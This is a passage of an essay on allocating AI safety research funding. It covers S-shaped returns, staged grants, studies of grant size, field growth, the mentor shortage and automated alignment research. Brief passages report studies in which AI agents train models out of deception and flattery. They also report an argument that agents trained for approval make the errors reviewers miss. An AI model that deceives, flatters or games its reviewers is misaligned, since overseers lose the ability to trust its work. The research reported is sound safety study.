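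The funder may also not know how much money each agenda needs. In the next table, the halfway point is the funding at which an agenda reaches half its full value. In the last two columns, every agenda works and is equally likely to have any of the three halfway points.

| Agendas funded | Halfway point is 50 | 10, 50 or 250 | 50, 100 or 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 3.15 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
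| 3 | 1.92 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

If some agendas might need only 10 units, the funder should support all ten agendas, because 20 units would take one of these to 80% of its value. If every agenda needs at least 50, the funder should concentrate on two to four. Knowing that returns are S-shaped is therefore not enough to choose between concentrating and spreading funding. It is plausible that an agenda needs only 10 units where hardly anyone has tried the work, but much less so where several groups have spent 20 units each with little result.

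Concentrating funding on one agenda is best when every agenda is expensive. If every agenda has a halfway point of 200 units, funding one yields 0.50, funding four yields 0.24 and funding ten yields 0.10.

### Staged funding

A funder can also start small and expand whatever shows progress. Suppose again that each agenda has a one-in-four chance of working and a halfway point of 50. The funder gives all ten agendas a trial of 10 units, and then divides the remaining 100 among the promising ones. If the trials show for certain which agendas work, the expected total is 1.11, more than twice the 0.50 from choosing four agendas at the outset. (Trying only eight is slightly better, at 1.14, because it leaves more money for the second stage.)

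Such clear results are unlikely when returns are S-shaped. After 10 units, an agenda that works has produced only 4% of its full value, which may be hard to distinguish from nothing.

| What the trials reveal | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Exactly which agendas work | 1.11 |
| Working agendas look promising 60% of the time, others 20% | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 0.39 |
| No trials, four agendas funded in full | 0.50 |

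Fairly poor trials are still worthwhile, but useless ones are worse than none because they use up half the budget. A funder should therefore decide what a trial ought to show before paying for it. It can't expect final results from 10 units, but it might look for a correct prediction, or a tool that people outside the project have started to use.

Staged funding can also magnify the effects of luck. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a funding competition in which applicants just above the cut-off went on to receive more than twice as much money as those just below it, partly because the losers stopped applying. Applicants so close to the cut-off were probably about equally good, so a funder who treats an earlier grant as a sign of progress may be giving more money to people who were only luckier. Short trials may also put off good researchers, who would have to give up secure work for a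 project that could end within a year.

### What studies of grant size have found

Researchers have written extensively about whether big grants achieve more than small ones. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers who received grants in 2002. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding to the power b, so b below 1 means diminishing returns. The table converts their estimates of b into the rise in impact that goes with a grant twice as large.

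| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 16% | 16% | 35% |

Only citations in chemistry rose by more than 100%, and the difference from 100% was not statistically significant. Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher who had a large grant with two who each had half as much. The two together produced 20% more very highly cited papers. Fortin and Currie argue that every grantee is an experiment, so funding more of them gives more chances of a major discovery.

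There may be an S-curve in their data, with impact staying flat below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but the sample is too small to be sure. Above that level, the number of papers rose roughly in proportion to funding in animal biology and chemistry (b was 0.98 and 1.12). Measured by number of papers, splitting a large grant in those two disciplines would therefore gain nothing, and splitting it into grants below the threshold could do harm.

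Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Of the 19 that tested whether larger grants go with better performance, 17 found a negative relation, no relation, or returns that levelled off or diminished above a certain size. The other two found benefits but did not test whether these shrank as grants grew.

The funding level at which returns fall off varies widely. At one NIH institute, laboratories' output decreased above about $750,000, while at another, returns to basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, though a "critical mass" may need only modest funding. Several of the studies they cite favour teams of about five to eight people, which broadly matches Kenna and Berche's preference for medium-sized groups.

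The best grant size also depends on the discipline. Duan (2022), in *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*, examined Chinese grants from 2011, when the average grant had just risen by about two-thirds. The results supported still larger grants in geography, larger teams but not larger grants in management, and no increase in either in physics. However, Duan excluded projects that had published nothing, so the comparison leaves out the worst failures.

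Citations and paper counts may miss work that opens new subjects. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure such work directly, using 182,810 grants in life science and medicine. They defined "emerging keywords" as the 5% of indexing terms whose use was growing fastest in a given year, and counted them in papers that grantees published in the six years after a grant began. Researchers with larger grants generally used more of these keywords, but not in proportion to the money. Grants of less than 5 million yen (roughly $45,000) produced the most keywords per yen.

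This result is weaker evidence for small grants than it appears, because the method favours them in two ways. Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the lead researcher's papers, though they acknowledge that large grants also pay for other people's work. They also divided everything a researcher published by the size of the grant, including work the researcher would have done without it. Suppose every researcher would use six emerging keywords anyway and each million yen adds one more. A grant of 1 million yen is then followed by seven keywords, and a grant of 10 million by 16, or 1.6 per million. The small grant looks over four times as effective, even though each yen adds the same amount in both cases.

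The same problem could lower Fortin and Currie's estimates of b, but they also made a comparison that avoids it. They followed the same researchers into the next grant period and found that those whose funding had increased did not publish noticeably more. This is better evidence that extra money achieved little.

### Many grants within a few agendas

Nearly all these studies concern grants to individuals or single groups in established fields, and almost half of the papers in Aagaard and colleagues' review cover medicine. A biologist with a small grant can still use textbooks, journals, instruments and trained students that other people have paid for, while someone with the same grant on an untried agenda may have none of these. So the studies can't show whether an agenda has a slow start.

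The studies of grant size also address a different choice. A funder who gives an agenda 50 units can give them all to one laboratory or divide them among ten. Supporting many people within four agendas fits both the studies' findings and S-shaped returns. It also gives each agenda several independent attempts, so one weak team is less likely to make a good idea look bad. The grants still have to be large enough to support serious work, and the recipients have to share tools and results so they can build on one another's work.

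### Dividing money among safety agendas

Suppose that each unit in the example is $100,000 and that an AI safety researcher costs $250,000 a year. The 50 units for an agenda would then pay for ten people for two years. A funder with $20 million could support four agendas at that level, or pay for four people on each of the ten agendas for the same two years.

Open Philanthropy's default assumption of logarithmic returns isn't enough to decide whether to concentrate or spread funding, because it describes the funder's grantmaking as a whole. Total returns can diminish even if each agenda has a slow start, as long as the funder pays for the best agendas first. A funder who assumed logarithmic returns for each agenda separately would spread the money over all ten and might get a return of 1.38 when 2.00 was possible.

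Google DeepMind's decisions in 2025 resemble the second stage of a staged plan. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority after they did badly in its tests, and it later advised starting with measurable tasks and simple methods, which in effect means running smaller, more informative trials. That rule is sensible for agendas that promise practical results soon, but it would probably end funding for an agenda such as Leo Gao's, which aims to understand small models completely first and to be of practical use later. For that kind of work, a funder could pay for progress towards a milestone the researchers named in advance.

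Funders also have to consider each other's funding. Someone with $2 million to give would add 0.24 to an agenda that already has $3 million, 0.14 to an unfunded one and 0.05 to one that has $10 million. The agenda with $3 million is the best choice, even though the unfunded one is more neglected.

Ten funders with $2 million each could easily miss the best plan. If each adopts a different agenda, the total is 1.38, and if they all follow the same fashion, it is 0.94. Aagaard and colleagues warn that the second outcome can happen by accident, when agencies apply similar standards of excellence without knowing what the others have funded. To reach the best total, 2.00, the ten would have to agree on four agendas and split the cost, perhaps through conditional pledges. Even a public list of what each agenda has received and how much more it needs would help.

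## Where AI safety sits on the curve

How a funder should divide money among safety agendas depends on which agendas are still in their slow start. Nobody can observe a returns curve directly, but several observable features of a field tend to change as it passes its inflection point.

| Indicator | While marginal returns are rising | Once they are falling |
|---|---|---|
| Useful results per entrant | Higher for each new group of entrants | Lower for each new group |
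| Reuse of tools | Each new tool finds more users than the last | New tools add little to existing ones |
| Time to train a newcomer | Shortens as courses and textbooks appear | Stops shortening, or lengthens |
| Mentors per trainee | Scarce, until former trainees become mentors | Plentiful, but short of good problems to hand out |
| Duplicated projects | Rare | Common |
| Links between groups | Forming quickly | Mostly in place |
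| Adoption by developers | Companies begin to use results | New results mostly refine what companies already use |

None of these is reliable alone. Adoption also depends on what companies want, for example, and one agenda can be full of duplicated projects while another has nobody working on it. Useful results per entrant comes closest to the marginal return, but nobody seems to have tracked it for AI safety. People have mostly counted researchers and papers.

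### How many people and papers

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew from about 300 to 600, and non-technical staff from 100 to 500. McAleese made an intuitive guess at each organisation's size after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

The near-tripling probably exaggerates the growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. McAleese also fitted growth rates to the newer data and got 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for non-technical work. At those rates, the field would have had about 570 people in 2022 and only doubled since. But the fitted rates are probably too low, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its current number of staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind,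 for instance, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010.

The 2025 total may also be too low. A commenter noticed that McAleese had consistently revised past years' figures upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. The count also leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. No comparable count seems to exist for 2026, but growth of 21% to 40% would put that year's total at about 1,300 to 1,500.

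From 2019 to 2026, three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

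Most of this growth came from outside the organisations set up to work on safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had one. The search probably missed about a tenth of such links, which is too few to change the result.

The boundary of the field is less certain, because the model had to separate safety from neighbouring subjects such as false statements by chatbots and the fairness of algorithms. If researchers now describe similar work in safety terms more often than they did in 2019, some of the growth is only a change in vocabulary. The conferences also exclude blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where much safety research appears.

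### Why these counts can't locate the inflection point

AI safety had 0.16 conference papers per technical worker in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025. The number of workers doubled and the number of papers rose more than fifteenfold, so the scaling exponent is about 4, compared with 1.37 for quantum computing. However, people whom McAleese didn't count wrote most of the papers, so the exponent doesn't show that returns increase that steeply.

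Even a perfect match between people and papers would not show whether returns are increasing or diminishing, because it doesn't measure how many of the papers are useful. Suppose a field grows from 200 to 600 researchers, its output grows from 100 to 300 papers a year, and 12 of the 300 are useful. If 2 of the earlier 100 were useful, the 400 additional researchers each contributed, on average, two and a half times as many useful papers as the first 200 did. If 10 of the earlier 100 were useful, the additional researchers each contributed a tenth as many.

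Paper counts are also a poor guide to how much effort an agenda receives. In McAleese's list, the organisations that mainly test models for dangerous abilities have about 100 staff, and the interpretability organisations have about 120. Yet the conferences accepted 55 papers on dangerous abilities and 657 on interpretability. Hundreds of people work on policy and governance, but it accounts for only 26 papers. Its results are mostly briefings, meetings and reports.

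### Mentors and training

Information about mentoring is better. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what limits AI safety organisations. A major constraint on technical organisations was the shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even with enough money, each senior person can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision.

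Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, also complains that she can raise the money for a team many times larger but can't find the people. METR has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article.

One forecast was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, or three to four for every technical worker in McAleese's count. The shortage of supervision seems to come after the fellowships, when graduates need a job with someone to supervise them, rather than during them. MATS plans for more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each group, or about two fellows per mentor, and SPAR, a part-time programme, offered over 130 mentored projects in spring 2026.

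Plenty of people also volunteer to mentor. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The share of applicants accepted as fellows fell from 33% to 4.3% between 2022 and 2025. So the field may be short of mentors whose judgement is already trusted by programmes and employers.

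When mentors are scarce, a single marginal return for the whole field is misleading. Suppose that each mentor can guide four trainees, and that a trainee adds 1 unit of value with guidance and 0.2 without it. If there are 100 mentors and 600 trainees, another trainee adds 0.2. Another mentor adds 3.2 by guiding four trainees who had no guidance, not counting the mentor's own research. With only 300 trainees, another trainee adds 1 and another mentor's guidance adds nothing. The marginal return from adding beginners can therefore be past its peak while the field is still short of experienced people.

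The time it takes to train someone is known only roughly. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, and about 75% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. Employers told MATS Research that even a three-month project is often too short to show who can work independently. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people who, despite an average of 15 years' professional experience, found entering the field their most complicated career change. Without figures from earlier years, nobody can tell whether training is getting faster.

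### Duplication, links and adoption

There is little evidence on duplicated projects. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects and mentor streams of four fellowships by theme. This can show which themes newcomers are moving into, but two projects on the same theme may address quite different questions. A more direct test would be to show mentors pairs of projects and ask whether finishing one would make the other unnecessary.

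Links between companies and outside groups are easier to see. Google DeepMind researchers led 42 of the conference safety papers and joined about 65 more led by people elsewhere. This suggests that outside researchers have some access to people who work with the newest models. Hundreds of other papers have no link to a safety organisation, and these counts don't show whether the people who wrote them read the dedicated researchers' work.

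Developers have adopted some results quickly. Google DeepMind's team found that linear probes beat autoencoders, and ten months later *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) described probes meant for Google's own products. Anthropic has used interpretability in audits of new models.

Companies may take much longer to adopt other good results. The people MATS Research interviewed said research and implementation are separate jobs at the leading AI companies. Someone implementing a safety method has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody outside the companies can study that work properly. So when a company doesn't adopt a method, the reason may be a shortage of engineers to implement it rather than poor research.

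### Interpretability and agent foundations

Agendas within AI safety differ greatly in size. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and pursue goals. It accounts for 27 of the conference papers, compared with 657 for interpretability. McAleese's list has three active organisations in the area, with eight staff in total. The technical list marks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had another ten, as closed in 2024, and the non-technical list includes it from that year as an advocacy organisation.

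One more researcher would increase the agent foundations staff by about 12% and the interpretability staff by less than 1%. Neglectedness therefore favours agent foundations by a factor of 15. Joining interpretability is still better if that field is more than 15 times as tractable, which is possible if agent foundations is at the bottom of an S-curve.

Its small size fits at least three explanations. Agent foundations may need concepts that a handful of people can't develop in time, in which case another 30 researchers might make everyone's work more productive. It may have used up its most promising ideas, so that people sensibly left. Or it may resemble pure mathematics, where people do good work alone or in pairs and a larger group wouldn't help much. Supporters could make the first explanation testable by saying what the 30 would achieve, and by when. (Conferences also give a poor view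 of this agenda, since many of its researchers publish elsewhere.)

Interpretability is easier to place on the curve because people have tested its methods. Tests of autoencoders were disappointing, so a newcomer who trains another variety is probably working well past the point of peak returns for that method. The same person might add much more by finding out whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

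### What AI labour changes

AI systems now do some of the work that newcomers used to do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. That would let someone who works 40 hours a week do about 20% more work. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because the bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and validation.

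These are scientists' own estimates, and Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that they spend some of the time saved checking what the AI produced. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, likewise found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance to have the output checked or revised. Liao and colleagues warn that faster progress on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

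A bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up a project. For example, a project might need six weeks of coding and experiments and four weeks of deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten. Even if they took no time, the project would still take four weeks.

AI can also reduce setup work, but this doesn't always reduce the number of users needed to justify it. In the earlier example, a software library took 10 researcher-years to write and saved each user a quarter of a year, so it needed 40 users to be worthwhile. If AI cuts the writing to one researcher-year and users still save as much, four users are enough. But if AI also makes the work the library replaces ten times faster, each user saves only a fortieth of a year, and the library needs 40 users again.

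The best evidence on AI labour in safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of five AI agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them against public benchmarks and shared their results on a forum. The best methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

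Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tried, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130, plus the cost of graphics processors, whereas one human idea could cost $1,200.

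Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. More telling, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For problems with a good benchmark, a junior researcher's suggestions may already add very little.

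Working together had both benefits and drawbacks for the agents. In one test, agents that could read one another's results closed 23% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 17% for agents that couldn't. This comparison used single runs, so the difference might be due to chance. The agents also converged on popular methods, and on flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach.

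All this depended on benchmarks that people had already written. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research has no such benchmarks, and that human judgement about it is often wrong in systematic ways. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Deciding which research to pursue has the same problem, so people can't simply hand that over to agents either.

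Bowkis and colleagues also worry that many results from similar models may share the same flaw. If a company relies on five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that a shared mistake spoils all five, the chance that they all miss the fault is at least 1 in 20. A hundred more tests with the same weakness wouldn't bring it below that.

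This makes people with good judgement more valuable relative to people who carry out instructions. MATS Research heard that senior engineers use AI agents far better than junior engineers, who often accept badly designed code. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution. That could worsen the shortage of mentors later, since today's senior researchers learned by doing junior work.

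### Research that arrives too late

A returns curve doesn't show when people do the work, but AI safety researchers may have a deadline. If a company releases a dangerous system in five years, a method that would have made it safe comes too late if researchers find it in year six.

Consider an agenda that takes 100 researcher-years to produce anything useful, with a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. A group of n people needs 100/n years, so with more than ten people

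chance of finishing in time = 1 − 10/n

The last column of the table allows for people getting in one another's way. It starts from the same ten people but assumes that each doubling of the group makes the work only 41% faster.

| People | Years needed | Chance of finishing in time | Chance with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 29% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 75% | 50% |
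| 80 | 1.25 | 88% | 65% |

A deadline gives the agenda a minimum size, even if its members gain nothing from working together. Five people who would eventually succeed contribute nothing by the deadline unless others join them. Past the minimum size, returns diminish quickly.

Two people can agree about the curve and still choose different agendas because they expect different deadlines. Success on this agenda is worth 3 units, while another agenda needs only 30 researcher-years but is worth 1. Each has 20 people. If the deadline falls at a random time in the next ten years, the longer agenda is worth 1.5 on average and the shorter one 0.85. If it falls at a random time in the next four years, the longer agenda is worth nothing and the shorter one about 0.63.

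AI labour might allow some slow agendas to finish in time. If it halved the work to 50 researcher-years, ten people would have a 50% chance of finishing in time instead of none. AI labour would also be a reason to postpone routine work that agents will soon do cheaply, and to prepare what the agents will need, such as benchmarks and ways of checking their results. But better AI researchers may arrive at about the same time as more dangerous systems. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, which would give safety research slower feedback than research on making models more capable.

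### Advice for newcomers and funders

Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the view that returns are still rising. Their agents could make progress cheaply because earlier researchers had built public benchmarks and tools for auditing models. Those benchmarks and tools became more valuable once agents could use them, much as the Protein Data Bank became more valuable when DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold. If returns are still rising, a newcomer should be willing to achieve little in the first year or two, and should aim to become a mentor or make something that other people can use. A funder should make long commitments, pay experienced researchers to supervise, and judge young agendas by whether they make later work easier.

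Someone who thinks the field is past its peak can point out that two of the three conferences accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did from 2019 to 2024. Fellowships are producing graduates faster than organisations can supervise them, and agents can already search for solutions to problems that have good benchmarks. If the field is past its peak, a newcomer would need a rare skill to justify joining, and might do more good by improving safety in an ordinary machine-learning job. A funder would stop paying for growth and spend more on checking existing results and getting companies to use them.

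The mixed view fits these observations best. Growth in the number of papers isn't evidence that an additional mentor would add little, and automated researchers' success on benchmarks doesn't show what another theorist could achieve. Employers in governance, for example, told MATS Research that candidates lacked direct experience of government, which people can't get from reading. Someone with ten years in a legislature may be a valuable recruit even if another recent graduate isn't.

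On this view, newcomers should choose a particular job before deciding whether the field needs them. They could ask who would supervise them, who is waiting for the result, and whether an AI agent could produce it just as well. The case for joining is weak for a beginner who has no supervisor and a problem that already has good benchmarks, and much stronger for an experienced researcher who can define a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

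With $250,000, a funder could pay for one researcher for a year, or for the model use of about seven agents running day and night. The agents are probably the better choice if a reliable benchmark exists, and the researcher is probably better if someone first has to work out what to measure. The funder may also need to hire another grantmaker. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, and some say they leave promising projects unfunded because they lack the time to assess them.
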